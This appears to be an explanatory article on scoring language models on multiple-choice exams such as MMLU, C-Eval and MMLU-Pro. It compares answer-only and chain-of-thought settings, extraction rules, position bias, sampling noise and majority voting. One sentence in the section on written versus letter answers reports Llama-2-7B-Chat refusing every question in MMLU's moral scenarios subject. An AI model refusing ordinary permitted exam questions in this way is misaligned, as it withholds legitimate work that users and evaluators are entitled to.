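# Answer-only and chain-of-thought scoring of language models on multiple-choice exams

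## Two ways to score a multiple-choice exam

Multiple-choice exams are among the most common tests of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An evaluator gives a model hundreds or thousands of questions, many of them from school, university or professional exams, and reports the percentage it gets right. The two usual settings are answer-only and chain-of-thought. In the answer-only setting, which many papers call "direct answering", the model gives just the letter of its choice. Chain-of-thought has the model write out steps first, and the evaluator scores the answer at the end. The same model often gets different scores in the two settings. The size of the difference depends on the subject and the model, so the choice of setting can change which of two models scores higher on the same questions.

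### What a language model does with a question

A language model processes and generates text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It starts from a text called the prompt and computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. The models in *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) have a vocabulary of 151,669 tokens. Software then picks one token, either the most probable or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, and adds it to the text. The model computes new probabilities from the longer text, and these steps repeat for each token of the reply.

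In letter-probability scoring, the prompt is an exam question followed by the word "Answer:". The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, including the letters A, B, C and D, and the evaluator takes the most probable of these four letters as the model's answer. The model does not need to generate any text. This method is old but still in use, and *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) includes scores of this kind for 80 models.

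Those 80 were all base models. A base model has had only the first and longest stage of training, in which it learns to predict text, and it has no particular tendency to answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on the later stages of training, gives an example. Given the opening words of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base supplied George W. Bush and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, the rights of plant breeders and the calendar for 2009. To get a usable exam answer from a base model, the evaluator has to write a prompt that the answer would naturally continue. Evaluators usually use a few-shot prompt, which shows a few solved questions in a fixed layout before the real one. "Five-shot" means five solved questions, and "zero-shot" means none.

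An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further to follow requests, so an evaluator can ask it for only a letter or for its reasoning too. A reasoning model is also trained to produce a long chain of thought before it answers, even if the prompt doesn't ask for one. Some reasoning models let the user turn this off. Qwen3, for example, has both a "thinking" and a "non-thinking" mode.

### The same question in both settings

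*C-EVAL* (Huang, Bai and colleagues, 2023) is a large Chinese exam for language models. One of its high-school chemistry questions shows the difference between answer-only and chain-of-thought scoring. Someone mixes a strong acid of pH 2 with a strong alkali of pH 13 at 25 °C, and the mixture has a pH of 11. What was the ratio of acid to alkali by volume? The options are (A) 11:1, (B) 9:1, (C) 1:11 and (D) 1:9.

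In the answer-only setting the prompt contains a line saying that these are multiple-choice questions in chemistry, perhaps some solved examples with a bare letter after each, then the question and the word "Answer:". The model's next token should be B. In the chain-of-thought setting the prompt is nearly the same, except that the solved examples include their working and the last line goes on with "Let's think step by step". The model then has room to write something like this:

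1. An alkali of pH 13 contains 0.1 moles of hydroxide per litre, and an acid of pH 2 contains 0.01 moles of hydrogen ions per litre. The mixture, at pH 11, has 0.001 moles of hydroxide per litre left over.
2. Let x be the volume of acid and y the volume of alkali. The acid cancels part of the hydroxide, so 0.1y − 0.01x = 0.001(x + y).
3. Collecting terms gives 0.099y = 0.011x, so x:y = 9:1, and the answer is B.

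To check the result, we can add up the ions in the mixture. Nine litres of the acid hold 0.09 moles of hydrogen ions, and one litre of the alkali holds 0.1 moles of hydroxide. That leaves 0.01 moles of hydroxide in ten litres, or 0.001 moles per litre, as required. Nobody could recall this answer without having met the question before. Working it out takes three conversions and an equation, and a solver could still choose D by mistake at the end, because it is the correct ratio inverted.

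Lambert illustrates the format with another chemistry question, but this one requires no working out: which of Na, S, N and Ca is the chemical symbol for sodium? Recall questions can be much harder. In a medical item from C-Eval, the model has to pick which of four ranges of particle diameter, between 1 and more than 5 micrometres, does the most harm in silicosis, a lung disease caused by breathing in silica dust. A model that has not retained the figure will struggle to derive it, however many steps it writes.

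In both settings the mark normally depends on the final choice alone, so a reply can be marked correct even when its reasoning is wrong. One of Huang and colleagues' sample replies answers a computer architecture question, which states that memory address 2500H holds the value 3500H and then asks for the operand at that address. The answer is therefore given in the question, but the model subtracted 1500H from 2500H, added the difference to 2500H, and got 3500H, option C. This arithmetic has nothing to do with the problem, but the reply counts as correct because C is the right option.

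### The gap and the rank reversal

The gap is a model's chain-of-thought accuracy minus its answer-only accuracy on the same questions, in percentage points. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) call it the gain in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, though it can be negative. It is a net figure. If writing out steps changes 80 answers in 1,000 from wrong to right and another 50 from right to wrong, the gap is (80 − 50)/1,000, or 3 points, even though 130 questions are marked differently.

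A rank reversal is a pair of models that swap order between the two settings. Suppose model P scores 60% in the answer-only setting and 62% with chain of thought, while model Q scores 55% and 66%. P leads by 5 points in the first setting and trails by 4 in the second. The order changes because Q's gap between settings is 11 points and P's is 2, a difference of 9 points, which is larger than P's initial lead. If every model had the same gap, there would be no reversals, and it would hardly matter which setting a developer published.

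### The exams

Most of the evidence on the two settings comes from a handful of exams. Random guessing would score 25% on average with four options and 10% with ten. A score means little unless it is clearly above this guessing floor.

- MMLU has 14,042 test questions in English with four options each, from real examinations and books across many subjects.
- MMLU-Pro is a harder successor to MMLU, with up to ten options per question.
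- C-Eval has 13,948 four-option questions in Chinese, in 52 subjects from middle-school history to the qualifying exams for physicians and tax accountants. Most come from mock exams, because models are more likely to have met the official national papers in training.
- GPQA consists of very difficult science questions at graduate level, with four options. Many developers report only a selected part of it, GPQA Diamond.
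- BIG-Bench Hard is a set of 27 tasks in logic and language, many of them with a fixed list of possible answers.

Much of the research on written reasoning uses two sets of mathematics problems that are not multiple-choice. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, and MATH-500 contains 500 problems from MATH, a larger collection of competition mathematics. Without options to choose from, a model is unlikely to guess the right answer.

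### How the two settings came about

Letter scoring came first because early language models were, in Lambert's account, little more than clever autocomplete. Evaluators showed the model a few solved MMLU-style questions, then either let it produce one letter or compared the letters' probabilities. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues introduced chain-of-thought prompting, in which the solved examples include reasoning steps for the model to imitate. Takeshi Kojima and colleagues found that year that the phrase "Let's think step by step" could produce similar steps without examples.

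By 2023 it was natural for a new benchmark to try both settings. Huang and colleagues reported C-Eval scores in the answer-only setting, with and without solved examples, and in the chain-of-thought setting with five solved examples. For the chain-of-thought examples, GPT-4 drafted explanations of the known answers to five questions in each of the 52 subjects, and the researchers corrected them by hand. The acid and alkali solution above is one of these. Writing out the steps did not appreciably raise the average score of any model they tested, although chain of thought had succeeded in arithmetic.

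Reasoning models made chain-of-thought scoring the default from late 2024 onwards. These models write at length before every answer, so the evaluator no longer has to ask for steps but does have to find the answer at the end of a long text. MMLU has also moved to chain-of-thought scoring. Lambert reproduces an MMLU prompt that includes a request for concise reasoning and two instructions to end with a sentence giving the chosen letter in parentheses.

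### What developers report now

Base models are currently tested with answer-only scoring on some exams and chain-of-thought scoring on others. The Qwen3 report and the StepFun Team's *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) both give enough detail to show this.

| Exam | Qwen3 base models | Step 3.5 Flash base model |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | five-shot, answer only | five-shot, answer only |
| C-Eval | not used | five-shot, answer only |
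| MMLU-Pro | five-shot, chain of thought | five-shot, chain of thought |
| GPQA | five-shot, chain of thought | five-shot, chain of thought |
| BIG-Bench Hard | three-shot, chain of thought | three-shot, chain of thought |
| GSM8K | four-shot, chain of thought | eight-shot, chain of thought |
| MATH | four-shot, chain of thought | four-shot, worked solutions |

The StepFun Team printed their prompts, which differ most clearly in the last line. The MMLU prompt ends with "Answer:", while the MMLU-Pro and GPQA prompts follow that word with a request to think step by step. The opening instructions for MMLU-Pro, unlike those for MMLU, also tell the model to think step by step and finish with its answer in a set form. Older, broader knowledge exams have kept the answer-only format, while newer, harder ones use written steps. Not every report shows which format it used. The base-model table in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*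 (2026) lists the number of solved examples in the prompt for MMLU-Pro, C-Eval, BIG-Bench Hard, GSM8K and MATH, but it doesn't mark the rows in which the model wrote out steps.

In the Qwen3 report, DeepSeek-V3 Base beats Llama-4-Maverick Base on MMLU, 87.19 to 85.16, but loses to it on MMLU-Pro, 59.84 to 63.91. The change from answer-only to chain-of-thought scoring may well have contributed to this reversal, but the questions and the number of options also changed. Only a comparison on the same questions can separate these causes, and developers' reports seldom include one.

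Released models are now usually scored with chain of thought, using their own reasoning mode. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses the version with maximum reasoning effort when comparing with rival models, including on MMLU-Pro and GPQA. It also reports each mode of its two models separately, with MMLU-Pro scores from 82.9 to 87.5. The StepFun Team likewise test their released model separately from the base model. They tell it to put its chosen option in a box, allow up to 256,000 tokens of text, and average over several attempts at each question. It scores 84.4 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 62.3 for the base model. Both models wrote out steps, so this 22.1-point difference is not a gap in the sense defined above. Most of it presumably comes from the extra training and the much longer reasoning.

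Answer-only scores for released models still appear, mostly in research papers. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) reports scores for Google's Gemma 4 with thinking off and on. It compared the probabilities of the answer options when thinking was off and took the letter from the last line of the reply when thinking was on, so turning on reasoning also changed how the answer was read.

Ariel and colleagues point out that the current flagship models of three leading developers reason by default and reject any request to switch the reasoning off. An evaluator can try to get an answer-only score from these models in two other ways. One is to ask for the answer alone, which gives a requested answer, though the model may not comply. The other is to write the opening of the model's reply and cut the reply off a few tokens later, which gives a forced answer.

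## How an answer-only score is produced

An evaluation program can get an answer-only choice from a model in three ways. It can compare the probabilities of the option letters, compare the probabilities of the options' full wording, or search the model's written reply for a letter. Researchers publish all three kinds of result simply as an MMLU or C-Eval score, although the results can differ by tens of points for the same model.

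### Comparing the letters

Letter-probability scoring takes the most probable option letter after the word "Answer:" as the model's choice. As a formula:

answer = the letter L in {A, B, C, D} with the largest P(L | prompt)

Here P(L | prompt) is the probability that L comes next, given the prompt. The rule ignores every other token, so a model gets the mark even if it gives the correct letter a probability of 1%, as long as the other three letters each have less. Some programs also divide each letter's probability by the total for all the letters, as *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) does when it measures confidence. This never changes which letter has the highest probability, but it can make a letter with a very low probability look like a confident choice.

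The method takes little compute and gives the same result every time. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), which introduces a university-level mathematics exam, adds that the method avoids having to extract the answer from a written reply, where a rigid rule may miss it in a sentence like "The correct answer is (c)".

The drawback is that the evaluator needs access to the probabilities. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, an audit of cybersecurity exams, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) had to leave GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 out of this part of the audit because the companies' interfaces did not provide the probabilities. Other services return only the 20 most probable tokens, which may not include every answer letter. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026), which puts survey questions to models, splits the leftover probability equally among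 the missing letters, but caps each one's share at the probability of the least probable letter that did appear.

### Comparing the options' wording

Option-text scoring uses the probability of the whole answer. The program adds an option's wording to the prompt one token at a time and reads how probable the model found each token. It supplies the tokens itself, as *JET* (2026) describes, so the model never gets to choose one. For an option c made of n tokens, the score is the sum of the logarithms:

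S(c) = log P(c₁ | prompt) + log P(c₂ | prompt, c₁) + … + log P(cₙ | prompt, c₁ … cₙ₋₁)

The option with the highest S wins. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, and since each probability is below 1, long options tend to lose. The usual correction is to divide by the number of tokens:

mean score of c = S(c) / n

*How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) uses this mean. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026) keeps the plain sum but gives every option the same number of tokens, so that length can't affect the result. Comparing letters takes a single run, but both of these methods require the model to process each option separately, which *From Understanding to Generation* (2025) counts as one run per option.

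Correcting for length leaves other problems. An option competes for probability with every other way of saying the same thing, so a model that gives "Rayleigh scattering" a high probability may give little to a correct option phrased as "scattering of sunlight by air". Researchers call this surface-form competition. Some versions also leave the list of options out of the prompt, which makes an option like "all of the above" meaningless. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, found such options in 78 of 1,140 sampled MMLU questions. They tested a related method in which four models rated each option alone from 0 to 100. On those 78 questions, the models scored 12 to 23 points lower with this method than when they were shown all the options and asked for an answer.

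### Letting the model write its answer

With generation, the model writes a reply and a rule r finds the letter in it. If the program always takes the most probable token, the procedure is:

yₜ = the token y with the largest P(y | prompt, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), for t = 1, 2, … until the reply ends

answer = r(y₁ y₂ … y_T)

Here T is the number of tokens in the reply, and r returns either a letter or nothing. Even for short replies, the choice of r can change the score greatly. One of the exams that Berriche and colleagues audited comes with three options for r. Primus-Merged, a small cybersecurity model, scored 0.3% when the entire reply had to match the answer and 80.0% on the same replies when only the beginning had to match. Its replies often began with the right letter and continued in prose.

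The program also needs a policy for replies in which r finds no answer. On another exam's multiple-choice questions, Llama-3.3-70B got 66.1% of its readable answers right, but answered only 24.7% of all the questions correctly.

### One question, four answers

The following numbers are invented. Suppose an instruction-tuned model gets a multiple-choice question about why a clear daytime sky looks blue, and the correct option is B. For simplicity, each word is one token and the logarithms are natural.

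| Option | Probability of the letter | Tokens in the wording | Sum of logs | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Reflection from the sea | 0.09 | 4 | −7.08 | −1.77 |
| B. Scattering of sunlight by air | 0.06 | 5 | −6.83 | −1.37 |
| C. Ozone | 0.01 | 1 | −3.51 | −3.51 |
| D. Dust in the upper layers of the atmosphere | 0.02 | 8 | −9.41 | −1.18 |

Letter-probability scoring picks A, but the four letters have a combined probability of only 0.18. The other 0.82 belongs to other tokens, mainly "The" (0.58) and "Based" (0.14), because this model tends to answer in sentences. Dividing by the letters' total raises A's probability from 0.09 to 0.50, which looks fairly confident. Some of the original 0.09 may not be for option A, since "A" could also begin a sentence such as "A clear sky looks blue because…".

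Option-text scoring without length correction picks C. "Ozone" is a single token with a probability of 0.03, and log 0.03 is −3.51. The five tokens of B have probabilities of 0.15, 0.6, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1. Each is at least 0.1, but their product is only 0.00108, and its logarithm is −6.83.

Dividing by length changes the choice to D. That answer starts with "Dust", which has a probability of only 0.01, but the words "of the atmosphere" are easy to predict after "upper layers". Their probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7 raise the average.

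Finally, the program lets the model write. The model starts with "The", continues with "correct answer is B", and gets the mark because B is right. With other numbers, it could have written any of the four answers.

An evaluator can keep using letter probabilities by starting the model's reply with words such as "The correct option is:". This forces an answer, so most of the probability should go to the letters.

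### How far apart the results are in practice

Berriche and colleagues compared token-probability scores with scores from written replies for eight open models. On RedSage-Bench, a cybersecurity exam, the two scores differed by about 5 points or less for six of the models. The other two models swapped rank, with Gemma-4-31B scoring 86.6% from probabilities and 45.7% from its replies, while Qwen3.6-35B scored 59.2% and 85.9%. Reasoning may explain some of the differences, because the written replies could include steps before the answer. Formatting probably matters too, because Gemma's written score on 100 MMLU questions rose from 59% to 90% after the researchers standardized the prompts, the generation settings and how answers were read from the replies.

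Starting the reply for the model can have an equally large effect. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) tested eight instruction-tuned models on MMLU. With ordinary letter-probability scoring, Gemma-2-9B got 33.9%, the lowest score of the eight. When the researchers began its reply with a phrase announcing an answer, it got 72.1%, the second highest. Adding an instruction to the prompt instead gave 70.2%. Gemma could evidently answer many of the questions, but when a model isn't about to write a letter, the order of the letters' small probabilities may be a poor guide to its choice. Qwen-2-7B hardly changed, going from 68.9% to 69.1%.

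Another check is to have people read the replies. In *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025), human readers identified the answer given in each reply from eight small models. The paper measured how well automatic methods agreed with the readers, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. When the prompt set no format for the answer, letter probabilities scored 74.7 and a set of text patterns applied to the replies scored 90.7. When the prompt did set a format, the scores were 94.1 and 97.9 respectively.

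Two studies from 2024 found large mismatches between the most probable letter and the written answer in older models, even though the prompts asked for a single letter. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) found that the two differed on 51.4% of MMLU questions for Llama-2-7B-Chat and on 9.0% for Mixtral 8x7B. Llama's accuracy was 34.9% by letter and 41.0% by written answer. The gap is only 6.1 points because a mismatch doesn't affect the score when both answers are wrong, and gains on some questions offset losses on others. Written answers didn't always score higher. Llama refused to answer any question in MMLU's "moral scenarios" subject, so its written answers got no marks there. The largest accuracy gap in the two studies was in *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), where Gemma-7B scored 30.2% by letter and 50.8% by written answer.

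### Tying each option to its letter

A model that has worked out which option is right must still give the letter attached to it. Researchers call this step symbol binding, and it can fail even when the model has found the right option. Molfese and colleagues describe a reply like "Answer: C. bank" to a question where "bank" was option B. Human readers marked such replies as having no valid answer, but a program looking for a letter would record C.

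According to Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, evaluators of early language models usually scored each option separately until Robinson and Wingate showed in 2023 that a prompt could list all the options together, as a human exam does. Robinson and Wingate also found that many models had trouble giving the same answer when the options were reordered.

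In *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) give the best evidence that choosing a letter is a separate skill. They took 88,910 questions from ten datasets and had a language model turn every option into a full statement. They then tested 95 models, with 0.1 to 104 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), in two ways. In the first test, the model scored each statement without seeing the options, and the statement with the highest mean log-probability per token counted as its answer. In the second, the model saw the question with its lettered options and was asked for only the answer.

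Small models often did much better with the statements than with the lettered questions. As size increased, accuracy on the statements rose only slowly, while accuracy on the lettered questions rose steeply and ended up much higher. Instruction tuning hardly affected the statement scores, but it let smaller models do better on the lettered questions than on the statements. Bondielli and colleagues conclude that size and instruction tuning improve a model's ability to act on what it has learned at least as much as they improve the underlying preferences.

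The statement score doesn't measure knowledge alone, because the probability of a statement also depends on its wording. The rest may not be only exam technique, since seeing the options side by side may make a question easier. In a control test on 51 models, the prompt included the options and the program compared probabilities. Accuracy grew with model size much as it did for written answers, which suggests that the difference came mainly from showing the options and less from whether the program read probabilities or text.

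### Letter and position bias

Models can also favour a letter or a place in the list, regardless of the option's content. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* by moving the correct answer of every MMLU question to A, then to B, C and D. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between each model's scores at its best and worst positions. None of the models used a thinking mode.

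| Model | Answer only, zero-shot | Answer only, five-shot | Chain of thought, zero-shot | Chain of thought, five-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

Large models are steadier than the smallest one, and writing out steps usually helps, but GPT-5.2's spread was widest with chain of thought and five examples. The examples can also create a bias if some letters appear as answers more often than others. In an extreme case, Wang, Ma and colleagues illustrated the format for opinion questions with "Answer: C", and letter-probability scoring gave C as Llama-2-70B-Chat's answer about 85% of the time.

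MMLU distributes its correct answers evenly over the four letters, so a model that favours A gains on some questions and loses on others, and a spread of 12 points doesn't make a published score wrong by 12 points. Individual answers are less stable than the total. Hanna and Feng rotated the options through all four orders and counted the questions on which a model changed its choice at least once. With direct answers on MMLU, the share was 20% for GPT-4.1 mini, 23% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 31% for Qwen2.5-7B and 55% for Llama-3.1-8B. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions that were easier for the models, it ranged from 6% to 30%.

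Changing answers is not the same as favouring a position. A common measure of favouritism starts from recall: r_A is the percentage of questions with the correct answer at A that the model gets right, and likewise for the other letters. If r̄ is the average of the four, the measure is their standard deviation:

σ = √{[(r_A − r̄)² + (r_B − r̄)² + (r_C − r̄)² + (r_D − r̄)²] / 4}

When Hanna and Feng asked Llama to reason first, it almost stopped favouring particular positions (σ fell from 5.56 to 0.81). It did not become much more consistent, though, and still changed its choice on 53% of the questions.

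Li and colleagues kept the letters in alphabetical order, so A was always the first option, and their results can't separate a preference for the letter from a preference for the position. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026) treats these as two influences on the letter probabilities and traces most of the letter imbalance in its pooled results to one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

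*The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* lists lower sensitivity to option order as a benefit of comparing probabilities. *Look at the Text* provides evidence against this for letter probabilities. When Wang, Hu and colleagues shuffled the options, written answers were more consistent than the most probable letters in three of four models, and equally consistent in the fourth.

### Three MMLU scores for one model

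In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the AI company Hugging Face, noticed that Meta's LLaMA models had much lower MMLU scores there than in Meta's paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the difference to the evaluation programs. The original MMLU program compared the probabilities of the four answer letters. HELM, from Stanford University, let the model generate its answer and checked for the correct letter. The leaderboard used the Evaluation Harness from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, which at the time compared the probabilities of each letter together with the full wording of its option.

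Hugging Face ran all three programs on the same models, with five solved examples in each prompt:

| Model | Original program | HELM | Harness, January 2023 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

LLaMA-65B scored about 15 points lower under the Harness, which put it behind Falcon-40B. It had beaten Falcon-40B by 7.8 points under the original program and by 6.6 under HELM, though all three methods are answer-only. The weakest models scored higher under the Harness. They were close to the 25% expected from guessing when scored by letter, but reached 33% to 35% when scored on the full wording of the answers. Difficulty with symbol binding would produce this pattern, but so would wording that gives away some of the answers.

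The prompts also differed slightly. The Harness left out the line naming the subject and added the word "Choices:". In a post on the leaderboard's forum, *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*, a user also blamed a fault in how the Harness split text into tokens, and said it lowered LLaMA models' scores by around 5 points on average. Such details matter because a letter with a space before it is often a different token from the letter alone. Stray spaces were still a problem in 2026, when the StepFun Team's *Step 3.5 Flash* reported removing them from the options of 470 MMLU-Pro questions.

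### What evaluation programs do now

EleutherAI's developers responded to the dispute by changing the Harness's MMLU test to match the original program. Comparing letters is still a common way to use the Harness, as *PalmX 2025* (2025) notes. That competition, on Arabic and Islamic culture, scores only the letters so that the length of an option can't affect the result. The Harness can compare probabilities or generate text, as *Gumbel Distillation for Parallel Text Generation* (2026) describes, and the settings for each exam determine which it does. Hugging Face has since archived the Open LLM Leaderboard, after evaluating more than 11,000 models, and maintains its own evaluation program, lighteval.

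A shared program makes scores easier to compare, but developers don't always use one or publish their full prompts. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) notes that Google's Gemini paper reported a five-shot MMLU score of 71.8%, but outside researchers obtained 65.22%.

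## How a chain-of-thought score is produced

To produce a chain-of-thought score, an evaluator must prompt the model to write out its reasoning, let it generate enough text to finish, and find its answer in that text. Each stage can change the score. This section uses C-Eval's question about mixing an acid and an alkali as an example, where the correct option is B (a ratio of 9:1).

### From the prompt to the mark

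A chain-of-thought prompt can include an instruction to reason step by step or solved examples that show the steps. In *Does Self-Consistency Improve the Recall of Encyclopedic Knowledge?*, Hoshino, Honda and Zhang (2026) told models to explain step by step and select one option. For answer-only scoring, they asked for just the option's symbol. *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the exam of that name, used five solved examples for each of the exam's 14 disciplines.

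The program then generates the reply. If it always takes the most probable next token, a method called greedy decoding, the model writes essentially the same chain on every run. If it draws tokens at random instead, a setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most probable ones. A temperature of 0 is equivalent to greedy decoding. According to Lambert, reasoning models almost always do best at temperatures above 0.

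Generation stops when the model ends its reply or reaches the evaluator's token limit. Hoshino and colleagues allowed 20 tokens for an answer alone and 1,000 for an answer with steps.

Suppose the reply to the chemistry question ends with "the answer is B". MMLU-Pro's program first searches for the words "answer is" followed by a letter, so it would record B. It then compares the letter with the answer key and gives one mark or none. If the reply had ended with "the ratio is 9:1", a person would still know which option the model meant, but the program would find no letter.

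### One chain out of many

The model could have written many other replies to the same question. If q is the question, z is a chain of steps and a is an answer, the probability that the model ends up giving a is:

P(a | q) = Σ P(z | q) · P(a | q, z)

The sum runs over every chain z that the model could write. There are far too many to list, but an invented example with three kinds of chain shows how it works:

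| Kind of chain | Probability of the chain | Chance that it ends in B | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets up the equation correctly | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| Swaps the acid and the alkali | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Makes vague remarks, then guesses | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.03 |

The products add up to 0.60 for B, the correct answer, and 0.40 for D, the inverted ratio. A single run samples one chain, so the model gets the question right in about six runs out of ten. Letter-probability scoring has no such sampling noise.

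Greedy decoding removes the noise, but the model then gets the question either always right or always wrong, so the score no longer reflects its 60% chance of answering correctly. It can also shift the average score. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) considers true/false questions on which a model's chance of being right is spread evenly between one third and one. The model averages 67% with ordinary sampling but 75% at temperature 0, because the right answer is the more likely one on three quarters of the questions. Miller therefore advises against lowering the temperature just to get steadier scores.

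### How large the noise is

Miller splits the variance of an exam score into two parts:

Var(score) = [Var(x) + E(σ²)] / n

Here n is the number of questions, x is the model's chance of getting a question right, and σ² is the variance of a single mark on that question. The first part comes from the choice of questions. Only the second part makes the score change when the same model takes the same exam again.

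If x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, Miller calculates that Var(x) is 1/12 and E(σ²) is 1/6. The standard deviation between runs is then √(1/(6n)), or 2.9 points on an exam of 200 questions, 1.3 points on 1,000, and 0.3 points on MMLU's 14,042. A 2-point gap on a 1,000-question exam could therefore easily be luck. These standard deviations are in line with the 0.25 to 1.5 points that Lambert quotes from the Olmo 3 project for most evaluations of reasoning models.

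Sampling several replies per question and averaging their marks divides E(σ²), the average variance in marks between replies to the same question, by the number of replies. In Miller's example, using four replies instead of one halves the total variance. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models on the same questions and found that sampling replies typically added more variance than the choice of questions, so averaging can make comparisons much more precise.

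### Majority voting

The program can also sample several chains for the same question, extract an answer from each, and take the most common one, a method called self-consistency. This estimates which answer has the largest P(a | q), whereas an ordinary run draws one answer at random from that distribution.

In the chemistry example, B has a probability of 0.6 on each chain. The chance that it gets at least three votes out of five is:

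0.6⁵ + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² = 0.08 + 0.26 + 0.35 ≈ 0.68

With 21 chains, the probability that the vote picks B rises to about 0.83. Voting also makes errors more consistent. If each chain had only a 0.4 probability of answering B and a 0.6 probability of answering D, a vote of five would pick B just 32% of the time. Voting improves an exam score if the right answer is the model's most common answer on enough of the questions. The right answer doesn't need a majority, since 40% is enough to win with many chains if three wrong answers have 20% each.

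Hoshino and colleagues used voting to reach 89% on MMLU with GPT-4o, which they describe as the best result with that model to date. Their program took the first valid letter in the last line of each reply, ignored replies without one, and settled ties alphabetically. To find out whether voting helps on questions that involve no equations, formal logic or other symbolic work, they sorted MMLU's 57 subjects into 18 for "symbolic reasoning" and 39 for "knowledge recall", mainly by looking for equals signs in the questions.

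| Model and subjects | Answer only | One chain | Vote of 20 chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, all | 83.26 | 87.86 | 88.93 |
| GPT-4o, symbolic reasoning | 75.45 | 90.38 | 91.94 |
| GPT-4o, knowledge recall | 85.56 | 87.12 | 88.04 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, all | 79.82 | 80.06 | 82.90 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, symbolic reasoning | 77.01 | 82.66 | 87.13 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, knowledge recall | 80.65 | 79.29 | 81.65 |

On the knowledge subjects, a single chain raised GPT-4o's score by only 1.56 points, and voting added another 0.92. Qwen2.5-32B scored 1.36 points below its answer-only score with one chain but 1.00 above it with voting. Hoshino and colleagues explain that even for a recall question, a model can write different plausible justifications that lead to different answers. Voting filters out some of the bad justifications, because answers that more chains agree on are more often right.

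The sorting is rough enough that high-school statistics counts as knowledge recall, so calculation may account for some of the gain in that group. The comparison also favours chain of thought, because it sets a vote over 20 chains against one sampled direct answer. A vote over 20 direct answers would show how much of the improvement comes from voting alone.

### When the program finds no answer

If MMLU-Pro's first text pattern doesn't match the reply, the program tries a second one, which looks for "answer:" followed by a letter. If that doesn't match either, it picks an option at random. Other evaluators mark the reply as wrong when they find no answer, and *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) leaves the question out of the calculation.

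Suppose a model reaches the right option in 70% of its replies, and the program can't read 10% of them. MMLU-Pro questions have 9.47 options on average, so a random pick is right about 10.6% of the time. If the unreadable replies are no better or worse than the rest, the three policies give these scores:

| Policy | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mark the reply as wrong | 0.9 × 70 | 63.0% |
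| Pick an option at random | 63.0 + 0.1 × 10.6 | 64.1% |
| Remove the question | 63.0 / 0.9 | 70.0% |

The random pick recovers only 1.1 of the 7 lost points, so a rival model that is right 66% of the time and always writes its answer in the expected form would still score higher. Removing the questions with unreadable replies gives the correct figure here only because of the assumption about those replies. If they were all on hard questions that the model would have got wrong, its true accuracy would be 63%, but removing those questions would still give a score of 70%.

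### How extraction changes scores and gaps

The extraction rule can affect a score more than the choice of model does. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test in which Qwen3-8B answered each of the 1,319 GSM8K problems once and the saved replies were scored with three different rules. Taking the last number in the text gave an accuracy of 90.37%, while a looser search for certain phrases and equals signs gave 54.59%.

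Scores from Molfese and colleagues show how the extraction method affects the gap. They tested their eight small models on MMLU-Redux, a set of 5,700 MMLU questions checked by experts, with a limit of 512 tokens. They extracted answers with two methods. One tried 18 text patterns in turn, and the other used xFinder, a language model trained to find answers in replies. The gaps below are calculated from their scores, and the answer-only scores come from the prompt that asked for just an answer in a set format.

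| Model | Chain of thought, patterns | Chain of thought, xFinder | Gap, patterns | Gap, xFinder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.2 | 75.8 | +3.1 | +3.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.6 | 71.6 | +3.8 | +4.8 |
| Phi-4-mini | 70.2 | 70.8 | +4.8 | +5.0 |
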